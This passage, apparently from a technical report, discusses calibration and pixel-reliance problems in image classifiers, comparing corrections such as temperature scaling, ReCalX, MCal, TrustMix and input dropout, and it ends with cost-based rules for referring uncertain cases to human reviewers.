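| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 0.055 |

For three of the four classifiers, blurring the masked region produced a far smaller error than filling it with zeros. The fourth, the ResNet50, had almost the same error under both. Some of the difference arises because a blurred region still shows rough colours and shapes, which makes the task easier. The comparison still shows how much a conclusion about masked images can depend on the fill.

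These figures can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because this kind of error has no sign. A two-label classifier has an error of 0.41 if it is right half the time at 87.5% confidence, and also if it is right 95% of the time at 55% confidence. The ResNet50's error was largest when little of the image was masked, while the error of most other classifiers grew with the masking. Underconfidence on whole photographs would produce the ResNet50's pattern, because masking lowers accuracy towards confidence, but the error alone can't confirm this explanation.

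### One temperature for each level of masking

The ReCalX column refers to Decker and colleagues' own correction. Ordinary temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one number, fitted on whole images. As the table shows, this made the ViT worse under zero masking. ReCalX uses a separate number for each level of masking:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T), where T depends on the share of the image that is masked

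To fit these numbers, Decker and colleagues made ten masked versions of each of 200 labelled photographs at every level. They found little benefit in using more than about ten levels. ReCalX lowered the worst error by more than 80% for every classifier and both kinds of fill.

ReCalX also made the importance scores more stable when the input changed slightly. More stable scores aren't necessarily more accurate, and the direct evidence of better accuracy comes from tabular data, not images. On an electricity dataset, Decker and colleagues removed the three highest-ranked features and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when they had used ReCalX to rank the features and by 24% when they hadn't.

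ReCalX affects a search for sufficient pixel sets only if the search uses a confidence threshold, since rescaling the scores leaves ReX's sets unchanged. Suppose the temperature were 2 for the toy image with seven of its nine pixels masked. The confidence from e and f would drop from 92.4% to 77.7%, and the pair would no longer pass a 90% threshold.

Such a threshold has to be interpreted with care even after recalibration. Each temperature is fitted to an average over many ways of masking the same share of the image, but a search picks an unusually favourable one. At 95% masking, most random sets of remaining pixels may be nearly unrecognisable, so the fitted temperature will lower the confidence a good deal. The classifier is right far more often on the pixels that a search selects than on random ones, so its recalibrated confidence may well be too low.

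### Correcting a skew towards one label

No temperature can turn "healthy" back into "tumour". Sridhar and colleagues therefore propose a stronger correction, MCal, which replaces each raw score with a weighted sum of all the scores plus a constant:

corrected scores = W × scores + b

They fit W and b so that the corrected label for a masked image matches the label the classifier gave the whole image, ideally with a separate fit for each level of masking. They measure missingness bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label frequencies on masked and whole images. If 50% of whole scans but 10% of masked ones get the label "tumour", the bias is 0.37.

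Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal with a ViT on brain scans, chest X-rays and slides of breast tissue, as well as on text and tabular data. MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining on masked inputs did, and they conclude that this bias is often superficial. A good argument for their conclusion is that if a linear adjustment of the final scores can restore the right label, those scores must still have contained evidence for it.

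However, the bias measure only counts how often each label is predicted. If masking turns 20 tumour scans into "healthy" and 20 healthy scans into "tumour", the measured bias is zero, although 40 answers have changed. Accuracy on masked inputs is a better check, and it improved at every level of masking in the reported tests. The fitting target for a tumour scan also remains "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour, so MCal partly learns which labels are common among whole scans.

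MCal suits tasks with few labels. It has six parameters to fit with two labels but 1,001,000 with ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting. When there are many labels, they suggest using only one weight and one constant per label, which makes 2,000 parameters for ImageNet.

A sufficient set found with MCal's corrected scores describes the classifier together with its correction. If the hospital runs the uncorrected classifier on whole scans, that set may not show what that classifier relies on. It therefore makes sense to use MCal as a comparison, finding sets with and without it. If the sets are much the same, the kind of skew MCal corrects probably did not create them.

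With a vision transformer, a researcher can leave some patches out of the calculation instead of filling the gaps. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* introduced this as a more natural way to remove part of an image, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) states that it avoids missingness bias. This claim calls for some caution, because MCal often did better than a ViT modified to ignore the masked patches in Sridhar and colleagues' results. Dropping patches is also too coarse to test scattered pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16, so a 5% set is about ten patches. The method also isn't available for ResNet or ConvNeXt.

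### When the shape of the mask gives the label away

Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the few pixels their search had kept, and took the high accuracy as evidence that the small sets contain real statistical signals. But a masked picture shows where the remaining pixels are as well as their colours.

Each CIFAR-10 pixel set kept about 51 of the image's 1,024 pixels. The choice of which 51 to keep can carry almost 290 bits of information, whereas naming one class out of ten takes 3.3 bits. Because a trained network's answer guided the search, the sets for "ship" might tend to lie along the bottom edge and the sets for "bird" in the centre. A new network could then learn to tell ships from birds by the position of the kept pixels, even if they were all the same grey.

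This weakens the retraining evidence. Random placement contains no information about the class, so leakage doesn't affect the results for networks trained on random pixels. On CIFAR-10, the selected pixels' lead of about 40 points combines the benefit of better pixels with any class information in their placement, and accuracy alone can't separate the two.

Training a network on the masks alone, with kept pixels white and the rest black, would help show whether the placement of the pixels reveals the class. If the network scored close to 10%, the level of guessing, the placement would carry little usable information, and Carter and colleagues' interpretation would stand. If it scored 80%, their retraining result would provide little evidence about the content of the pixels. Another option is to fill the gaps with noise or with plausible content from a second model, which makes the outline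 harder to detect. Sridhar and colleagues note that elaborate replacements can introduce artefacts of their own.

Nobody retrained the first network, so leakage does not invalidate the finding that it keeps its answer on a small set of pixels. But the mask's outline might influence that network too, as the flatworm and crossword example suggests. To test this, a researcher can keep the mask and fill its openings with pixels from an unrelated photograph. If the network still gives the same label, the mask's shape is producing it.

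### Networks that learned from masked images

EVA's pretraining on partly hidden images may have prepared it for masked ones. ConvNeXt V2, the version that Kelly and colleagues tested, had similar pretraining. Both families may need few pixels because they were pretrained on incomplete images, rather than because they use only a small part of a complete one.

Small pixel sets can arise without masked pretraining. The three networks in Kelly and Chockler's study needed only 4% of pixels on average, and their standard versions learned from whole labelled photographs. Masked pretraining might still explain why EVA and ConvNeXt needed fewer pixels than the other families in the 2025 comparison. However, EVA's pretraining only roughly matches the test. It hid less than half of each picture, in whole patches, while ReX hides about 95% and leaves irregular groups of pixels.

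A fair test would pretrain two copies of one architecture on the same images, one by reconstructing hidden parts and the other by predicting labels. After identical fine-tuning, ReX would measure how much of the image each copy needs. If the copy trained by reconstruction needed much less, that would strongly support the hypothesis. Masking whole patches as well as single pixels would also be useful, because that copy's advantage should be largest for the kind of masking used in its pretraining.

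Kelly and colleagues offer a version of this interpretation. In response to the concern that masked images are unfamiliar to the classifiers, they point out that the classifiers still respond to them sensibly, and that sufficient sets almost always lie inside or overlap the region a person would outline as the object. They suggest that set size indicates how well a classifier copes with unfamiliar images like these, which would mean that Inception, with the largest sets, copes worst.

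The overlap with outlines is reassuring about gross errors, but a set can overlap the object and still depend mostly on the background. A larger problem is that this reply is hard to reconcile with the safety warning in the same paper. Users want a car's camera network to recognise a stop sign from the 5% not hidden by a branch. But a network that recognised the sign from the same 5% and ignored a pedestrian painted across the remaining 95% would be alarming. Both networks would have the same sufficient sets, so only changes to the rest of the image can distinguish them.

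### High confidence and measured underconfidence

Kelly and colleagues call the large classifiers highly confident, while Hekler and colleagues found ConvNeXt and EVA checkpoints underconfident. Both can be true, because a highly confident classifier may be right even more often than its confidence implies. The main text of the 2025 paper gives no confidence figures that would rule this out.

The paper may also be referring to confidence on the small sets rather than on whole photographs. It reports in its conclusion that some model types remain very confident even when the set is small, but that confidence on some sets is very low. Without figures it is hard to know how common each case is, but the search method gives some reason to expect low values. ReX adds pixels until the original label first overtakes its rivals. Unless the last step changes the probabilities a lot, the top two labels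 are then nearly tied, and neither can have much more than 50%. High confidence would require a large jump at that step, as in the toy image, where adding pixel e raised the probability of "fox" from 7.6% to 62.2%.

Overconfidence on these sets would be easy to check by comparing the classifier's mean confidence on them with its accuracy. By definition, the classifier gives each set the same label as the whole photograph, so its accuracy is the same on both. The result would apply only to sets chosen by the search. On randomly masked images, accuracy would be much lower, and the gap between confidence and accuracy could have the opposite sign.

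Hekler and colleagues also tested other checkpoints, and their underconfidence figures are for whole photographs, so they don't rule out overconfidence on masked ones. None of the four networks in Decker and colleagues' image table is a ConvNeXt or an EVA, so those results don't settle the question either. For now, the evidence supports only the first half of the claim that these classifiers combine tiny pixel sets with excessive confidence. Anyone with the exact checkpoint and a few hundred labelled images can test whether the confidence is excessive.

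### Controls to run

The following tests distinguish reliance on a pixel set from an effect of masking. They require the classifier's output and a few hundred images from the setting where it is used. Only the last test requires correct labels.

1. **Blank images.** Classify a fully masked image with each baseline value. If a label already wins here, disregard small sets for that label.
2. **Several baseline values.** Test each set with at least black, the mean colour and a blur. Zero after normalisation is often the mean colour, so using both may amount to one test. Then repeat the search with each baseline, since a set that fails under a new fill may have a close substitute.
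3. **Random subsets.** Compare each set with random pixels of the same number, and with the same mask moved to a random place. The second comparison preserves the shape.
4. **Foreign pixels.** Keep the mask and fill its openings with pixels from an image of another class.
5. **Removal.** Mask only the set and leave everything else visible. As a comparison, mask an area of the same size and shape elsewhere.
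6. **Recalibration.** Before using any confidence threshold on masked images, fit a temperature for each level of masking and check the calibration error on images kept aside for the purpose.

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the share of images that keep their label in three situations that look identical if one measures only the size of the set:

| Test | The classifier relies on the set | Other parts would do as well | The mask helps to produce the label |
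|---|---|---|---|
| Set alone, original baseline | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Set alone, other baselines | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Same mask, moved | 8% | 61% | 58% |
| Same mask, foreign pixels | 3% | 4% | 55% |
| Set removed | 12% | 91% | 88% |
| Same-sized area removed elsewhere | 95% | 96% | 90% |

With 400 images, each of these shares has a margin of error of at most 5 points, so differences as large as those in the table would be clear. Mixed results are likely in practice, and a user should examine them separately for each important label, because a shortcut may affect only one defect type or one diagnosis.

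The removal test deserves the most weight in a decision about trust. If the label usually stays the same when the set is removed, the classifier does not depend on that set alone, however small the set is. If the label usually changes, and changes far less often when a similar area elsewhere is masked, the set matters and someone should look at what it contains. In a weld inspection, the set would ideally lie on the crack. If it lies on the clamp that holds the part, the factory can test whether the classifier relies on the clamp, without masking, by photographing the same part in a different one.

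## Correcting misplaced confidence

A classifier's confidence may not match its accuracy, or its answer may depend on too little of the image, and these faults need different repairs. The usual repair for confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same positive number. This does not change which label scores highest on whole or masked images, so accuracy and every sufficient pixel set that ReX finds stay the same. A hospital could remove nearly all of a classifier's calibration error and still have one that recognises pneumonia from a marker in the corner of the film. Making a classifier use more of the image requires different training or data.

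### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for neural networks in 2017. It is a form of post-hoc recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's confidence without retraining the model. It inserts one number, the temperature T, into the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

In the earlier example with the scores 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 halves the scores and lowers the confidence from 93.6% to 73.6%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores and raises the confidence to 99.7%.

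An overconfident classifier needs a temperature above 1. The ConvNeXt and EVA checkpoints that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident, so they need a temperature below 1, which raises their confidence.

T is set to the value that gives the lowest log loss on labelled images not used in training. Suppose a classifier has two labels and its top score always leads by 2, so its confidence is always 88.1%. If 75% of its answers are right, the best temperature is 1.82, which lowers the confidence to 75%. If 95% are right, the best temperature is 0.68, which raises it to 95%. The lead varies across real images, so the fitted temperature is a compromise. A few hundred images can be enough because only one number has to be fitted.

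A single temperature can't correct a classifier that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. The earlier classifier was right 80% of the time when its confidence was 90%, and 70% of the time when its confidence was 60%. If it has two labels, a temperature above 1 lowers the 90% towards 80%, but it also lowers the 60% towards 50%. A temperature below 1 raises both, which makes the overconfident answers worse.

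With more than two labels, temperature scaling can also change which of two images has the higher confidence. Suppose the top label scores 3 on both images. On the first, one other label scores 2 and the rest score too low to matter. On the second, ten other labels score 0. At T = 1 the confidences are 73.1% and 66.8%, but at T = 0.5 they are 88.1% and 97.6%. If the least confident images are sent to a reviewer, recalibration may therefore change which images are sent, even though no predicted label has changed.

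### Isotonic regression and splines

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed near that level, on the condition that the corrected value never falls as the original rises. Here is an invented example with 100 answers at each level:

| Original confidence | Right answers out of 100 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50 | 50% |
| 65% | 62 | 60% |
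| 75% | 58 | 60% |
| 85% | 80 | 80% |
| 95% | 90 | 90% |

Accuracy drops from 62% to 58% between the second and third levels, which breaks the condition, so the method merges the two levels and assigns both their joint accuracy of 60%. The same procedure would repair the classifier that no single temperature could. After the merge, however, no threshold can separate answers that had 65% confidence from those that had 75%.

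Hekler and colleagues used a version that fits one strictly increasing curve to the probabilities of all labels together, which keeps the labels in the same order on every image. Fitting a separate curve for each label can change that order, including which label comes first. They also tested spline calibration, which joins short cubic curves at fixed points into one smooth correction.

Both methods need more labelled images than temperature scaling does, because they fit a whole curve. If only 20 of the available images have confidences near 95%, the correction in that range depends on those 20.

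### Results on ordinary photographs and medical images

Hekler and colleagues fitted the corrections on a tenth of ImageNet's validation photographs and tested them on the rest. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. ConvNeXt became the better calibrated of the two, which suggests that most of its original error was uniform underconfidence that a single parameter could correct. Temperature scaling barely changed the Swin Transformer's calibration. Hekler and colleagues suspect something in its design, but errors in opposite directions at different confidence levels would produce the same result.

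Isotonic regression and splines gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six classifiers. A fourth method mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with an equal probability for each label. It added little for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT.

The order reversed on the four medical datasets, where temperature scaling and the mixing method were the most reliable. Corrections worked about as well on skin lesions as on everyday photographs, but less well on breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. A shortage of images may explain why flexible curves did poorly on the small breast dataset, but not why they did poorly on the retinal dataset, which is by far the largest. Users with medical images therefore have reason to start with temperature scaling and switch to a more flexible method only if it does better on images set aside for the comparison.

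### Why a correction fitted on clean images can fail

All these corrections were least dependable on the images that differed most from the ones used to fit them. Hekler and colleagues fitted each correction on ordinary photographs and tested it on the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C. The corrections helped the newer classifiers at the two mildest severities and progressively less after that. At severities 4 and 5, every method raised EVA's ECE, with temperature scaling raising it by 0.018 and 0.034 respectively.

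Correction also had mixed results on real photographs. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but harmed it on the much harder ImageNet-A. It harmed EVA even on ImageNet-V2, while ResNet and ViT improved on both sets.

This is because a temperature fitted on clean images corrects the gap between confidence and accuracy on those images, and the gap changes as the images get worse. The next table shows the gap for the two invented classifiers from the earlier discussion of damaged images, before and after each gets the temperature that suits its ordinary images. One classifier is underconfident at first and the other is overconfident. For simplicity, the calculation assumes two labels and the same confidence for every image in a given row of the table.

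| Images | Underconfident at first: before | After | Overconfident at first: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −9 points | 0 | +4 points | 0 |
| Moderately damaged | −4 points | +4 points | +10 points | +6 points |
| Severely damaged | +5 points | +8 points | +21 points | +19 points |

The underconfident classifier gets a temperature of about 0.67, which raises its confidence everywhere, including on images where it was already too high. The overconfident classifier gets about 1.2, which correctly lowers its confidence at every severity, but by far too little. Correction likewise harmed EVA and helped ResNet and ViT in the measurements.

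Although correction can do harm compared with no correction, the corrected newer classifiers still had a lower ECE than the corrected older ones, even under severe shift. Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with a simple correction such as temperature scaling for uses that need reliable confidence. That is good advice when images stay close to the calibration set. Their ImageNet-A result is evidence against correcting when images differ more, because ConvNeXt had a lower calibration error there without correction.

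### Temperature scaling and ensembles on satellite images

An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. If three networks give "fox" 95%, 90% and 20%, their average is 68%. Networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images, so an ensemble's confidence can fall when the images change, even if no one has collected examples of the new images.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with temperature scaling on satellite and aerial images. They used eight networks pretrained on such images, seven pretrained on everyday photographs and a baseline with random filters, and trained only a final layer for each of four classification tasks. On clean images, the two pretrained groups had similar mean accuracies (84.7% and 83.9%) and mean ECEs (0.034 and 0.038).

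They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities. At the third severity of cloud, mean accuracy over all 16 networks was 34%, and almost every network was overconfident. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, changed the mean ECE as follows:

| Pretraining | Clean images, uncorrected | Cloud, severity 3, uncorrected | Cloud, severity 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
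| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

The networks were nearly calibrated on clean images, so the fitted temperatures were presumably close to 1 and had little effect. The networks pretrained on satellite images had a larger error than the other group, but Lehmann and colleagues caution that the pretraining images may not be the cause, because the two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe.

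The ensembles removed some of the error at severity 3, but most of it remained. For one network, Prithvi, the ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 and raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. Each ensemble consisted of five final layers on top of the same unchanged network. If cloud distorts that network's description of the image, all five layers receive the same distorted description and are likely to agree. The result is therefore weak evidence about ensembles of fully separate networks, which take several times as much compute to train and run.

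Combining classifiers that are already underconfident in a full ensemble can lower their confidence further, as earlier work on softened labels found. It makes sense to average first and then fit a temperature to the whole ensemble.

Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents many possible functions and measures how much they disagree. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud, with comparable accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. If the error on clean images is underconfidence, the Gaussian process has the same tradeoff as an uncorrected ConvNeXt, with less overconfidence on bad images but underconfidence on good ones.

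### Lowering trust as images become less familiar

Instead of applying one correction to every image, a method can correct unfamiliar images more strongly. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, do this in three steps:

1. Measure how far the network's internal description of the image lies from those of the training images, allowing for how widely the training images themselves spread in each direction. This is the Mahalanobis distance.
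2. Convert the distance into a trust weight w between 0 and 1, using a very small network whose weight can only fall as the distance grows.
3. Mix the classifier's scores with fallback scores, giving the classifier's scores the weight w and the fallback 1 − w.

By default, TrustMix's fallback is the average of the classifier's predictions over the training images. In a simplified version where the fallback gives all labels equal scores, a weight of 0.5 halves the gaps between the scores 4, 1 and 0. Confidence falls from 93.6% to 73.6%, as it would with a temperature of 2, but only on images where lower confidence is warranted. The real fallback scores differ between labels, and TrustMix also adjusts each label's score for its uncertainty, so it can change the predicted label, which temperature scaling cannot.

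On a ViT, Ziomek and colleagues fitted all the methods on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-C at its highest severity:

| Correction | ECE, ordinary | ECE, severity 5 | Log loss, ordinary | Log loss, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.84 | 3.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 | 0.79 | 3.27 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.022 | 0.113 | 1.06 | 9.60 |
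| TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.74 | 3.28 |

Temperature scaling more than tripled the calibration error on damaged images, which suggests that this ViT, like Hekler and colleagues' EVA, was already underconfident. TrustMix avoided that increase and gave a much lower ECE on ordinary photographs. On damaged ones, its ECE of 0.021 is statistically indistinguishable from the uncorrected classifier's 0.028, and its log loss is no better. Its advantage here is that the user doesn't have to choose between good calibration on ordinary images and good calibration on damaged ones.

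On another network, a WideResNet that sorts small pictures into 100 classes, TrustMix lowered the ECE at the highest severity from 0.288 to 0.192, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.225. The remaining error, about 19 points on average, is still too large to rely on confidence when deciding which answers to accept.

TrustMix can be fitted without damaged images because ordinary images also differ in how typical they are. When Ziomek and colleagues removed the least typical images from the calibration set, performance on damaged images suffered much more than when they removed the same number at random. Users who discard odd or poor photographs from a calibration set therefore remove the examples such a method uses to learn when to lower its trust.

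The distance must also reflect the kind of change that causes mistakes, because a defect that does not affect the distance would not reduce trust in the prediction. In these tests, larger distances were only moderately associated with worse predictions, with a rank correlation of 0.39 for the ViT (1 would mean identical ordering).

### Using unlabelled images from the new conditions

People who know where a classifier will be used can often collect images there long before anyone has time to label them. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, use such unlabeled images during training. They start from the observation that a change in the images spoils calibration only if answers with the same confidence have a different accuracy under the new conditions.

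Suppose a road-sign classifier gives 80% confidence to some clean signs and some dirty ones. It is right on 90% of these clean signs and 65% of these dirty ones. By day, 60% of the signs given this confidence are clean, so overall accuracy on them is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 65% = 80%. At night, only 20% are clean, and accuracy drops to 70% while confidence is still 80%. If the classifier gave the clean signs 90% confidence and the dirty ones 65%, it would be calibrated both by day and at night.

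Dong and colleagues add an output layer that estimates how likely each label is for each image. During training, they compare the average estimate for the original images with the average for the new ones at every confidence level, and penalise the difference. This requires retraining the network, so labels and pixel sets may change as well.

The tests with the largest shift used networks trained on two collections of handwritten digits and applied to photographs of house numbers. The ECE, which is enormous here, changed as follows:

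| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Expectation consistency loss | Correction using labels from the new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.215 | 0.010 |
| ResNet20 | 0.682 | 0.681 | 0.368 | 0.005 |
| DenseNet40 | 0.808 | 0.772 | 0.384 | 0.009 |

Accuracy changed by about two percentage points at most. The new method did far better than temperature scaling, but a calibration error of 0.2 to 0.4 is still too high for practical use. The last column is the most useful for practitioners because it shows that labels from the new conditions almost completely fix calibration. They don't fix accuracy, so a classifier that is usually wrong will still be usually wrong, but with low confidence.

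The method assumes that an image's correct label has the same probability in both settings and that only the mix of images changes. It also depends on the additional layer, which learns from labelled images from the original setting. If that layer is also wrong about the new images, the procedure matches wrong estimates, which may be why so much error remained on the house numbers.

### Calibrating prompt-tuned CLIP

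Prompt tuning tends to leave CLIP underconfident on familiar classes and overconfident on new ones, so a single temperature can't correct both. A temperature fitted on the familiar classes will probably be below 1, which makes the model even more overconfident on new classes. Some methods therefore set a different temperature for each new class based on the text representation of its name, while others change the tuning itself.

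Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026), in *M-PFT*, trace the problem to the lists of numbers with which CLIP represents class names. They think of each list as an arrow and measure the angles between arrows. Tuning can push the arrows of familiar classes closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart, and can move the arrows of new classes away from where pretraining had put them. If θ is the angle between two class arrows and τ is the factor by which CLIP multiplies similarities, the probabilities of the two classes satisfy

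|ln(p₁ / p₂)| ≤ 2τ × sin(θ / 2)

With τ = 100 and an angle of 1°, confidence in one of two labels can't exceed 85.1%, however clear the image is. The limit rises to 97.0% at 2° and is effectively 100% at 10°. The formula therefore explains underconfidence only between classes separated by very small angles. Ahamed and colleagues use the formula to motivate their method, and they report a weak link between angles and calibration error across datasets for familiar classes.

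One method adds two penalties during prompt tuning. The first grows as a class vector gets closer to its nearest neighbour, and the second as the vector moves away from its original position. Across nine prompt-tuning methods and 15 datasets, this lowered the average calibration error on new classes. Results on familiar classes remained competitive with other methods, and accuracy was comparable.

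Tuning prompts during use raises a classifier's confidence whether or not its answer is right. The procedure makes several altered copies of each incoming image, keeps the copies with the clearest predictions and adjusts the prompt to reduce the entropy of their average prediction. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is 0.67 for a 60–40 split and 0.33 for a 90–10 split, so reducing it makes the prediction more confident.

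In *Prompting without Panic*, Hebbalaguppe, Kandar and colleagues (2025) start from a more informative prompt to reduce the miscalibration that tuning causes. A language model supplies visual attributes for each class, and the prompt includes the two most relevant. During tuning, an extra loss term keeps descriptions of the same class together and those of different classes apart. Average ECE was 0.041, compared with 0.117 for ordinary tuning during use and 0.061 for an earlier calibrated method. In Sharifdeen and colleagues' tests, untuned CLIP already had an ECE of about 0.04. The studies differ in detail, but the comparison suggests that the method mostly undoes the damage from tuning and doesn't improve on CLIP's original calibration.

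### Making a classifier use more of the image

Carter and colleagues tested two remedies for reliance on a few pixels. One was an ensemble of five networks that differed only in their random starting values. The other was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of each picture's pixels to zero, both in training and in use. Besides enlarging the sufficient pixel sets, both remedies changed accuracy on ordinary and artificially damaged CIFAR-10 pictures:

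| Network | Ordinary pictures | With input dropout | Damaged pictures | With input dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.2% | 75.1% | 80.4% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 74.1% | 80.4% |

With input dropout, ResNet18 made about one more mistake per 100 ordinary pictures and about five fewer per 100 damaged ones. The ensemble of five ResNet18 networks raised accuracy on both, to 96.1% on ordinary pictures and 77.0% on damaged ones. Carter and colleagues suggest that the ensemble's members rely on different small signals, so it becomes confident only when several of them are present. They recommend either input dropout or ensembling for high-stakes uses.

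The larger pixel sets are weaker evidence than they seem, because the search required a fixed level of confidence, such as 99%. Anything that lowers confidence makes that level harder to reach. Temperature scaling did this for VGG16, and averaging networks that disagree also lowers confidence. With input dropout, random deletion during the search would also remove a fifth of the pixels the search was trying to keep. For the ensemble, a search with ReX could show whether lower confidence explains the larger sets.

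The improvement on damaged pictures doesn't share this weakness, but it may not apply to every kind of damage. Some of the damaged pictures are noisy, and noise resembles the random missing pixels in the network's training pictures. Only separate results for each kind of damage would show whether the network also does better on fog, for example.

The size of a sufficient set can also mislead in the other direction, since EVA was also trained on incomplete images but its sufficient sets are very small. The removal test is a better check on any remedy. If the remedy works, masking the suspect region changes the label less often than before.

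Once the shortcut is known, changing the data is more direct. Suppose a factory has 1,000 photographs of cracked welds and 1,000 of sound ones, and a red clamp appears in 900 of the cracked and 100 of the sound. A network could reach 90% accuracy by looking only at the clamp. If the factory photographs more parts until half of each group shows the clamp, the clamp alone gives 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, so training no longer favours using it. Giving the rare combinations more weight also balances the data without new photographs, but then 100 pictures carry half the weight given to cracked welds, and the network may memorise them.

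Balancing works only for shortcuts that somebody has noticed and recorded. Another approach penalises a network during training when pixels outside the relevant region influence its answer. Carter and colleagues point out that a person must first mark the relevant pixels, and that the maps measuring each pixel's influence can be unreliable. Training a network to resist deliberately altered images isn't a substitute, since a network trained this way also gave confident answers on tiny, meaningless sets of pixels. Carter and colleagues regard better training data as the real solution and their own two remedies as partial.

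### What researchers have tested on large pretrained classifiers

The evidence is much stronger for correcting confidence than for correcting reliance:

| Remedy | Can the answer change? | Models in the tests described here |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | ConvNeXt, EVA, BEiT, ViT and others; pretrained networks for satellite images |
| Isotonic regression, splines | Not if one increasing curve serves all labels | ConvNeXt, EVA, BEiT, ViT and others |
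| Ensembles of final layers | Yes | Pretrained networks for satellite images |
| TrustMix | Yes | ResNet and ViT on ImageNet; smaller networks |
| Expectation consistency loss | Yes | Mostly small networks; also a ViT |
| Calibrated prompt tuning | Yes | CLIP |
| Full ensembles and input dropout, to reduce reliance | Yes | Small networks on CIFAR-10 |

Ziomek and colleagues say their networks were trained on each benchmark's own training images, so their ViT may not have had the very large pretraining of the models this report covers. The corrections for masked images, ReCalX and MCal, have been tested on vision transformers, but they concern the reliability of explanations, not confidence on whole images. These studies leave open whether input dropout during fine-tuning would make a large ConvNeXt or EVA less dependent on a few pixels, so a user who needs that effect would have to measure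 it.

### Applying a correction and checking that it works

Reliance comes first, because retraining changes the scores and makes any earlier correction obsolete.

1. Run the removal test on images from the place of use. If a shortcut drives the answers, change the data or the training before adjusting confidence.
2. Divide the labelled images into a fitting set and a checking set. Keep all images of one patient, vehicle trip or production batch in the same set, and keep the odd ones.
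3. Look at the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level. If it has the same direction throughout, fit a temperature. If the direction changes and there are thousands of images, try isotonic regression or splines as well.
4. On the checking set, compare the corrected classifier with the uncorrected one, overall and for each important label.
5. Repeat the comparison on images from the worst conditions the classifier will meet. If the correction does harm there, label some of those images and fit again, or try a method that responds to unfamiliar images.
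6. Store the correction with the exact checkpoint, image preparation, label list and prompts. Refit it whenever one of them changes.

Several signs show that a correction has failed. The simplest is that the gap between confidence and accuracy reappears, or changes direction, on the checking set. If two random halves of the fitting set give clearly different temperatures, the set has too few images or mixes groups that need different corrections. Another bad sign is a lower ECE with a higher log loss. On the ViT, isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.058 to 0.022 even for ordinary photographs, but raised log loss from 0.84 to 1.06 because some correct labels received probabilities close to zero.

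Once the classifier is in use, regular spot checks have to replace the checking set. If its answers have an average confidence of 98%, a random sample of 200 should contain about four mistakes. Ten or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so someone should then stop relying on the confidence figures and find out what has changed in the images.

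## Deciding when a person should take over

A confidence score has no effect without a rule for acting on it. The usual rule is to accept the classifier's answer if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise have the classifier abstain and a person review the case. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a missed defect costs a factory 50 times as much as a false alarm, which is a sound part that a person examines for nothing. If p is the probability that a part is defective, passing it has an expected cost of 50p. Referring it costs 1 − p, because the check is wasted only when the part is sound. Referring is cheaper when

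50p > 1 − p, or p > 1/51, which is about 2%

The factory should therefore refer every part to a person unless the classifier gives "sound" a probability above about 98%. If there are several kinds of defect, the factory has to add their probabilities. A part with 97% for "sound", 1.5% for "crack" and 1.5% for "pore" goes to a person because the defects total 3%, although neither reaches 2% alone.

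The rule works only if the 2% is real. Take 1,000 parts to which the classifier gives a 1% probability of a defect:

| Parts that are really defective | Cost of passing all 1,000 | Cost of referring all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (calibrated) | 500 | 990 |
| 50 (overconfident) | 2,500 | 950 |

The rule passes the parts in both cases. With the overconfident classifier, passing them costs more than two and a half times as much as referring them to a person.

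Small probabilities are very sensitive to this kind of error. If a two-label classifier needs a temperature of 2 to be calibrated, a predicted defect probability of 2% corresponds to a real one of about 12%. With a threshold of 2%, every part with a real risk between 2% and 12% therefore passes unchecked. The factory can recalibrate the classifier or lower the threshold to a predicted 0.04%. Both fixes send the same parts to a person, and both stop working when the images change.

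The calculation also assumes that the person catches every defect. If reviewers catch a share h of them, referring is worthwhile when p > 1/(1 + 50h). At h = 80%, the threshold rises to 2.4%, and reviewers still miss a fifth of the defects referred to them.

### Error rate against the share of cases answered

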